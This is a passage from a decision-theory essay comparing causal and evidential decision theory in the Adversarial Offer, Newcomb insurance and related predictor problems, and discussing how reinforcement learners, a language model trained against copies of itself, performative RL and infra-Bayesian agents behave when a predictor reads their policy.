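Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer's "orthodox" CDT agent acts on the probabilities it had before deliberating. Schwarz thinks an agent should maximise expected utility at the moment of choice, when it knows what it is about to do. By that standard, buying B1, buying B2 and declining are all mistakes, and the buyer should remain undecided until his indecision resolves itself. If the seller can't predict how it will resolve, the buyer profits on average and has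 no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday. Schwarz adds that this buyer will outperform EDT buyers. That is true only of EDT buyers who lack access to similar randomness, since EDT would recommend using it.

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz says he knows of nobody who has defended the orthodox version and proposes calling it "strawman CDT". The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied in the comments that Brad Armendt, for one, defends a view that deserves the name. Gallow described orthodox CDT as permitting an option at a given time if it has the highest expected utility at that time, whether or not the agent's beliefs have settled. Schwarz accepted this, provided that the relevant time is the moment of choice.

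His solution faces a problem if the seller can foresee how indecision will end. Brian Skyrms, who developed a theory of how deliberation unfolds, valued indecision as the average of the options the agent is torn between. In Death in Damascus, if dying is worth −10 and surviving 0, that average is −5. But if Death can foresee where an undecided traveller will end up, indecision means certain death and is worth −10. Choosing either city then looks better, at −5, because the traveller doesn't know where Death is waiting. Indecision is therefore unstable, and so is choosing either city. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) similarly argues that other attempts to save CDT with mixed decisions calculate expected utilities incorrectly in many cases.

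Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with a case in which Death is always right about undecided travellers but only 60 percent accurate about those who simply decide. Deciding on either city gives a 40 percent chance of survival and staying undecided gives none, yet neither decision is ratifiable. Schwarz is tempted to say that the traveller should just pick a city. He also considers saying that every option is forbidden, or that the theory yields no recommendation.

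In the Adversarial Offer, he thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box when the seller can foresee everything. He would accept that someone who knows they will foolishly buy a box has reason to pay the $0.20. That leaves CDT without an argument for buying nothing. In a problem with no stable option, declining looks better than buying only to someone who treats buying a box as evidence that it is empty, as EDT does.

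### Buyers with vague beliefs or a dislike of risk

The proof that CDT buys a box assumes the buyer assigns one precise probability to each forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest he might instead consider several probability distributions, including one under which B1 is probably empty and another under which B2 is probably empty, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If the chance that a given box is full could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, buying it has a worst-case expected loss of 25 cents, so he declines. He still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution.

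This looks like the most promising repair, because it keeps the central idea of CDT and stops the loss. But it gives up the principle, which many people find attractive, that a rational agent should always accept one of two roughly opposite bets at these odds. Buying B1 and buying B2 are such bets, because when the seller expects a purchase, one box is full exactly when the other is empty. Seamus Bradley has argued that agents with imprecise probabilities need not follow the principle. The repair also makes the buyer cautious when nobody is trying to exploit him. If a stranger had filled one box by some unknown but innocent method, the buyer would turn down a bet that pays $3 for $1 unless he was sure that the chance of winning was above a third.

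Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, gives a reason to take such vagueness seriously. Borchert argues against the assumption, common among decision theorists, that they can start from whatever probabilities an agent has and leave it to others to say which it should have. If evidence can be too unspecific to justify a precise probability, one alleged counterexample to CDT fails.

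A buyer who dislikes risk might also keep his dollar. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon considers the Frustrater, a closely related problem in which CDT seems to recommend a gamble when the agent should play safe. Solomon shows that CDT recommends the gamble only to agents that are neutral about risk. Defenders of CDT can therefore adopt a risk-averse version of it, or say that the urge to play safe is irrational.

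The more accurate the seller, the less risk aversion protects the buyer. At an accuracy of 0.75, she can offer any prize below $4 and still profit, and at 0.9, any prize below $10. With a prize near $10, the buyer would see at least an even chance of gaining nearly $9 against a possible loss of $1. A buyer cautious enough to refuse that bet would also have to refuse many other good ones.

### What a loss of money proves

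Defenders of CDT can also question whether getting poorer shows that a theory is wrong. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which EDT agents do worse than followers of one causal theory. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed and publicly says "Up" or "Down". A Predictor, who has already forecast the agent's strategy but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, the agent gets 40 units for saying "Up" if the guess is right and 400 if it is wrong, and nothing for saying "Down". After tails, the payoffs are as follows.

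| After tails | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Agent says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Every sensible agent says "Up" after heads. After tails, an EDT agent says "Down", because an accurate Predictor will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which gives the agent 44. But its answer then reveals the coin, so it gets only 40 after heads and averages 42. An agent following Gallow's causal theory says "Up" both times, so the Predictor learns nothing and has to guess at random. This agent averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

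Weatherson thinks comparisons of wealth can't decide between EDT and CDT, so he doesn't conclude that EDT is wrong. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, the EDT agent would be the richer one. But the two theories disagree only after tails, and the size of that prize doesn't affect what either recommends there. He also observes that CDT is now a family of theories, which all recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem but disagree about cases where the better option depends on the forecast.

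His warning applies to the usual argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer. It is a weaker defense of the CDT buyer in the Adversarial Offer, who ends up with less money than he started with, whereas the EDT agent in Weatherson's game always leaves with at least 40 units. Oesterheld and Conitzer stress the difference between losing money and gaining less than others, because for any theory one can invent a problem that rewards followers of another.

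Gallow himself has described a case where CDT leads to such a loss. Schwarz discusses it under the name Utility Cycle With Switching. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A Predictor has forecast both choices. It put nothing in the box it expected the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it is going to keep A, then A is empty and B holds $100, so swapping would leave it $40 better off. If it is going to swap, A holds the debt and B is empty, so swapping again leaves it $40 better off. A CDT agent therefore always swaps and, if the Predictor is infallible, always loses $60. An EDT agent keeps its box and loses nothing.

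Swapping is ratifiable, so Schwarz can't reuse his answer to the Adversarial Offer. He says instead that the set-up disfavours CDT agents, as Newcomb's problem does, because the Predictor puts the debt in whatever box they take first. This position is consistent, but a CDT agent still pays $60 for nothing whenever somebody can predict both of its choices.

Critics accuse both CDT and EDT of giving advice at one time that conflicts with their advice at another. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), by Gerard Rothfus, argues that, under the assumptions behind these charges, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has the same fault. If so, CDT's defenders need not be embarrassed by inconsistency alone. They would still have to explain the purchase on Tuesday, which costs the buyer money even when it is his only decision.

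### Newcomb insurance

In Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, a CDT agent also makes two decisions, but nobody profits from them. Ahmed wanted to answer the common argument for two-boxing that a one-boxer could always have done better by taking both boxes. He tried to show that the same objection applies to CDT.

The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the Predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Betting that it was right is better if the Predictor's accuracy is above 0.75. The table gives the total payoffs.

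| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

After choosing boxes, an agent that trusts the Predictor bets "right". A CDT agent that foresees this takes one box if it thinks the Predictor probably forecast one-boxing, and both if not. It therefore follows the first or the third row. But the fourth row pays $50 more than the first whatever the forecast was, and the second pays $50 more than the third. Ahmed concludes that a CDT agent could have done better too, and that the complaint is no reason to prefer CDT to EDT.

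Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that the complaint makes sense only for things the agent controls. While choosing boxes, the agent doesn't control its later bet and should treat it like another person's act. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma could have done better by both cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, to get from the first row to the fourth, the agent would have to change both its choice of boxes and its bet, and it never controls both at once.

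If the agent did control both decisions, Schwarz thinks it should be undecided between the second and fourth rows, which gives it an average of $75 when the Predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end. When the agent makes the decisions separately, he recommends taking one box and then betting on "right", for about $125 with a nearly perfect Predictor, so the agent does better when it can't choose a whole plan. I think his reply defends CDT well in this problem, but he can't use it for the Adversarial Offer, where a single purchase under the buyer's full control is enough to lose money.

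Neal answers that nobody could run Newcomb insurance without simulating the participants. He imagines a participant who uses CDT to choose between the second and fourth rows. A display shows their current choice, and they can press a button to switch between one box and two until a hidden timer runs out. Settling on one box makes the fourth row look better, and settling on two makes the second row look better, so they keep pressing the button. Their final choice depends on exactly when the timer runs out.

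The two rows are equally good only if the participant thinks the Predictor is equally likely to have forecast one box or two. If the final choice is also unpredictable, the forecast will be right half the time, but the problem requires an accuracy above 0.75. To do better, the Predictor would have to foresee every stray thought that affects the timing, and Neal thinks only a detailed simulation could do this.

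With such a simulation, the participant has to consider that they may be the copy. Neal calculates that taking one box and betting "right" is then ratifiable and worth nearly $125, more than any other stable choice. CDT and EDT both recommend it, and the participant has no reason to change their mind when it is time to bet.

Neal's argument that the problem is otherwise impossible depends on how people deliberate. Participants who accept Schwarz's point and treat the later bet as settled have a stable choice of boxes, so a Predictor could sort them into categories as before. Neal expects many others to keep comparing whole plans, and says that one can't exclude them from a problem meant to test CDT. A seller of boxes, however, can exclude any buyers who waver between B1 and B2 until closing time and make her offer only to the rest.

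## Learning agents whose policy the predictor reads

A buyer who keeps finding empty boxes might learn to stop buying. But if the seller tracks how he currently chooses, her predictions change whenever he does, and what he learned from earlier offers may no longer hold. Any agent that revises its policy by trial and error has this problem when a Predictor reads the policy.

In reinforcement learning, agents adjust their policies to increase their rewards. The standard theory assumes that an agent's environment responds only to the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. In its "Newcomblike decision processes", rewards may also depend directly on the policy, which here means the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action. In one example, a self-driving car randomly picks a careful or an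 aggressive style each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks good. If they learned that such cars always drive carefully, many would cut in front of them, and careful driving would earn less reward than the random trials suggested.

### Why the learner ends up taking both boxes

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and taking both boxes adds 5. The Predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the probability that the agent's current policy one-boxes. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

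p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Policy earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A value-based learner keeps an estimate of what each act earns, chooses the act with the higher estimate more and more often, and sometimes tries the other one. If it starts at p = 0.5, it finds that two-boxing earns 5 more, so it two-boxes more often. The Predictor then fills the box less often and both estimates fall, but the gap between them stays at 5. The learner ends up always two-boxing and earns 5, whereas always one-boxing would earn 10. This can happen even if its estimates are accurate throughout, because they compare acts under the current policy, and no single act changes p.

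Bell and colleagues prove that if the policy of a learner in this class converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, under which every act the learner still takes is at least as good as any other. The theorem requires the learner to choose the acts with the highest estimates in the long run, and its estimates to become accurate for the policy it settles on. Three widely used methods (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) meet the second requirement if they keep trying every act, adjust their estimates at suitable rates, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy. The learner cannot settle on a policy under which some other act is better, because it would eventually discover this through its experiments and start taking that act.

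A learner that stops experimenting too early can get stuck at one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing earns more. This good result is luck, since stopping early could also leave it stuck with any other act.

The result also depends on what the Predictor reads. Bell and colleagues point out that if the Predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, the learner faces an ordinary problem. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 6, so the learner comes to prefer one-boxing. They think a Predictor that reads probabilities is more realistic for artificial agents, since somebody with the source code could know the probabilities without knowing how each random draw will turn out. In that case, given the policy, the act provides no further evidence about the prediction. An EDT agent that knew its own p would therefore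 also take both boxes, so this learner's two-boxing is not peculiar to CDT.

### Learners that never settle

Every environment that responds continuously to the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always picks whichever city looks better can never follow that policy. It stays in Damascus until its estimates favor Aleppo, then moves, and Death's predictions change to match.

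A learner that shifts its probabilities more smoothly can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated a lopsided version in which meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The smoother learner reliably found this policy when it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

Slowness does not always help. Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem has three acts, and the only ratifiable policy mixes them evenly, but close to that policy the learner's adjustments push it away. They prove that even the smoother learner almost surely never converges there. They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss is ten times as large as a win and the opponent plays with the learner's own probabilities. They have simulations but no proof for that game.

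These theorems also apply to the Adversarial Offer, which Bell and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the seller draws a sample choice from the buyer's current policy and puts $3 in each box that the sample did not pick. If the buyer always declined, both boxes would always be full, so declining is not ratifiable and a learner cannot settle on it. When a learner that has been declining tries a box, it gains $2. It then starts buying that box regularly, and the seller comes to predict this and leaves the box empty. The learner then loses $1 on each purchase until its estimate of the box's value falls.

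Another of Bell and colleagues' results limits these losses. It constrains how often a learner that nearly always takes the best-looking act can take each act in the long run. Always buying the same box loses $1 a round, while declining loses nothing, whatever the policy. If the frequencies settle and the learner spreads its experiments evenly, it can't keep neglecting an option that is plainly better than what it usually does. Purchases must therefore shrink toward zero as a share of its choices. The learner never adopts a stable policy of declining, but its past losses keep it from buying most of the time, which CDT's reasoning fails to do. A smoother learner might do better still by learning to choose between the boxes at random, for an average gain of 50 cents a round.

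### A language model trained against its copies

The theorems cover learners that estimate the value of acts. Bell and colleagues leave open what happens with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy to make well-rewarded acts more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on the language model Kimi K2.6, reports an experiment with such a method.

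The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each copy 1 point and mutual defection earned nothing, while a lone defector got 2 points and a lone cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the training procedure drew 16 responses, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and made the above-average ones more likely. If the model cooperates 90 percent of the time, cooperating earns about 0.8 points and defecting about 1.8, so training makes defection more likely. But with these payoffs the model's average score equals its probability of cooperating, so it falls as training proceeds.

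One reader of the note thought that a method which lowers the average reward must have gone badly wrong. Others replied that it was working as the theory predicts, since the trained model would earn more than the original against any fixed opponent. They are right about what the method improves, but their reply doesn't show that this was worth improving when the opponent is always a copy.

Readers extended the argument to Newcomb's problem with a reward of 10p − x, where p is the model's probability of one-boxing and x is 1 if the response one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes. All the responses in a batch come from the same model, so they share the same p and differ only in x. The two-boxing responses therefore score higher, and training lowers p. The argument applies to common policy-gradient methods, and nobody in the discussion gives a theorem as general as Bell and colleagues' results.

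Training also changed what the model said about decision theory. When asked 1,000 times which theory is correct, it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. Of its answers to 130 questions about CDT and EDT, 24 changed from favouring only EDT to favouring only CDT, and two changed the other way. The note presents this as showing that the effect is possible, in an environment designed to make it easy to see.

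A footnote in the note applies EDT to a copy that is unsure of its own probability of cooperating and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect its twin to cooperate with probability 2/3, which gives it 1/3 of a point on average. If it defects, that probability is 1/3 and it expects 2/3 of a point, so under EDT it should defect. For EDT to favor cooperating, the copy's choice would have to be stronger evidence about its twin's choice, as it would be if the copy thought it was either certain to cooperate or certain to defect. Experience tends to weaken this evidence, because an agent that has watched itself choose many times has a good idea of its own probabilities and learns little from one more choice.

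### Learning the value of a whole policy

A learner can avoid the trap by comparing policies instead of acts. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that one-boxes half the time over a long stretch earns an average reward of 7.5. If it one-boxes 51 percent of the time over another long stretch, the average rises to 7.55, which shows that it should one-box more. Some readers of the note on Kimi suggested evolution strategies, which make small random changes to a model's parameters and favour the variants that score best. Each variant has its own probability of one-boxing, and those that one-box more often find more full boxes.

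Work on "performative" reinforcement learning, which grew out of research on forecasts that change what they forecast, draws a similar distinction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the performatively stable policy, one that is best in the environment it brings about, if that environment is held fixed. This closely resembles ratifiability. The usual way to find a stable policy is repeated retraining, which means deploying a policy, observing the environment, finding the best policy for that environment, and deploying that one. In Newcomb's problem, the first retraining produces a policy of taking both boxes, because two-boxing is better for any fixed probability that the opaque box is full.

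A performatively optimal policy earns the most once the environment's response is included, which in Newcomb's problem means one-boxing. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably finds an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation. The algorithm estimates how the total reward changes when the policy changes slightly, much as in the comparison of 50 and 51 percent. The guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly and the reward to include a bonus for randomness in the policy, large enough to outweigh the effects of that response. Because the algorithm maximizes the reward with this bonus included, its policy in Newcomb's problem would still take both boxes occasionally.

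### The infra-Bayesian experiments

An agent that already knows how the Predictor works can compare policies by calculation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests such an agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice for agents whose hypotheses may not include a full description of the world. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described the theory's purpose as dealing with this situation, which is called "non-realizability". The agent may keep a set of probability distributions without assigning probabilities to them, and it picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward.

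In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The Predictor reads the probability p with which the agent's policy one-boxes, and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It predicts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 2α).

This is the same as drawing a choice from the agent's policy and reporting the opposite with probability 1 − α. At α = 1 the Predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and at α = 0.5 it is guessing. The agent's average reward in dollars works out at

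11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11),

so one-boxing more often helps if α is above 0.55 and hurts if it is below.

| Accuracy (α) | Always one-boxing earns | Always two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.9 | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

Over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent consistently chose the best policy, two-boxing below 0.55 and one-boxing above it. Its average rewards matched the calculated optimum. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same reward.

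The abstract says the simulated agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents", which is more than the experiment shows. The paper compares the agent with the optimum and discusses CDT and EDT only in prose. According to the paper, an EDT agent would also one-box, but for the wrong reason.

The agent also learns nothing in this test. Its programmers gave it the payoffs, the Predictor's accuracy and the fact that the Predictor reads its current policy, and it computes the value of each policy on a list. Because the agent already has this information, worst-case reasoning makes no difference, and a program that maximised expected reward over the same list would make the same choices. The experiment shows that an agent which evaluates policies can be built and behaves as intended, but not that an agent could discover from its rewards that a Predictor is reading its policy.

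Worst-case reasoning does matter in two of the paper's other tests, neither of which has a Predictor. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and the one that usually gives the higher reward may carry a rare loss of 1,000. When nearly all worlds contained this trap, a conventional Bayesian agent that began by expecting almost no traps suffered the loss in 65 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. Caution reduced rewards in worlds that were nearly always safe, where the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

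The theory covers more cases than the experiments. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of online essays, formalises opaque, transparent and noisy versions of Newcomb's problem for an agent that faces them repeatedly, along with XOR blackmail. Kosoy's proposal for Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent learns not to run the costly simulation, also depends on repetition.

### A Predictor with an out-of-date policy

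All these results assume that the Predictor reads the agent's current policy. The experiment with the $1 and $10 boxes does not cover a Predictor that has only an older version, but the consequences are easy to work out from the experiment's payoffs.

Suppose a Predictor with perfect accuracy reads the agent's policy once and never again. The contents of the box then depend only on the old policy, and two-boxing earns $1 more in every round. An agent that still believes the Predictor is up to date keeps one-boxing and loses that dollar. The opposite mistake costs more, because an agent that two-boxes when it wrongly thinks the Predictor is out of date gets $1 instead of $10. If s is the probability that the Predictor reads the current policy, always one-boxing beats always two-boxing by an average of s × $10 − $1, so it is better when s is above 0.1.

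An infra-Bayesian agent that refused to put a probability on s could reach a different answer. Suppose it also knows nothing about the old policy and plays a single round. If it one-boxes, the worst case is an out-of-date Predictor that expected two-boxing, and the agent gets nothing. If it two-boxes, it gets at least $1. An agent following the worst-case rule would therefore take both boxes, even though one-boxing is better on average whenever the chance that the Predictor is up to date exceeds 10 percent. If the agent knew that its old policy always one-boxed, it would one-box under the same rule, because that guarantees $10. The agent's success in the published experiment therefore depends heavily on being told which policy the Predictor reads.

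The Predictor might also update slowly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies environments that depend on their own previous state as well as on the current policy, such as website users who take time to adapt to a change. In Newcomb's Problem, the Predictor could fill the opaque box with a probability equal to its estimate of p, and after each round move that estimate a tenth of the way towards the agent's current p.

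If an agent that has always one-boxed switches to two-boxing, it earns $11 on average in the first round, then $10, $9.10 and $8.29, and eventually $1. One-boxing would have earned $10 every round. After three rounds the agent has earned 10 cents more than it would have by one-boxing, so a learner that judged the switch at that point would keep it, but after four rounds the agent is behind by $1.61.

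Rank and colleagues analyse one remedy, which is to keep each policy in place for several rounds before retraining so that the surroundings can adjust. Here the learner must also compare what each policy earns after the Predictor has adjusted to it. Their methods look for a stable policy instead, and with the Predictor's estimate held fixed, the next retraining would still recommend two boxes.
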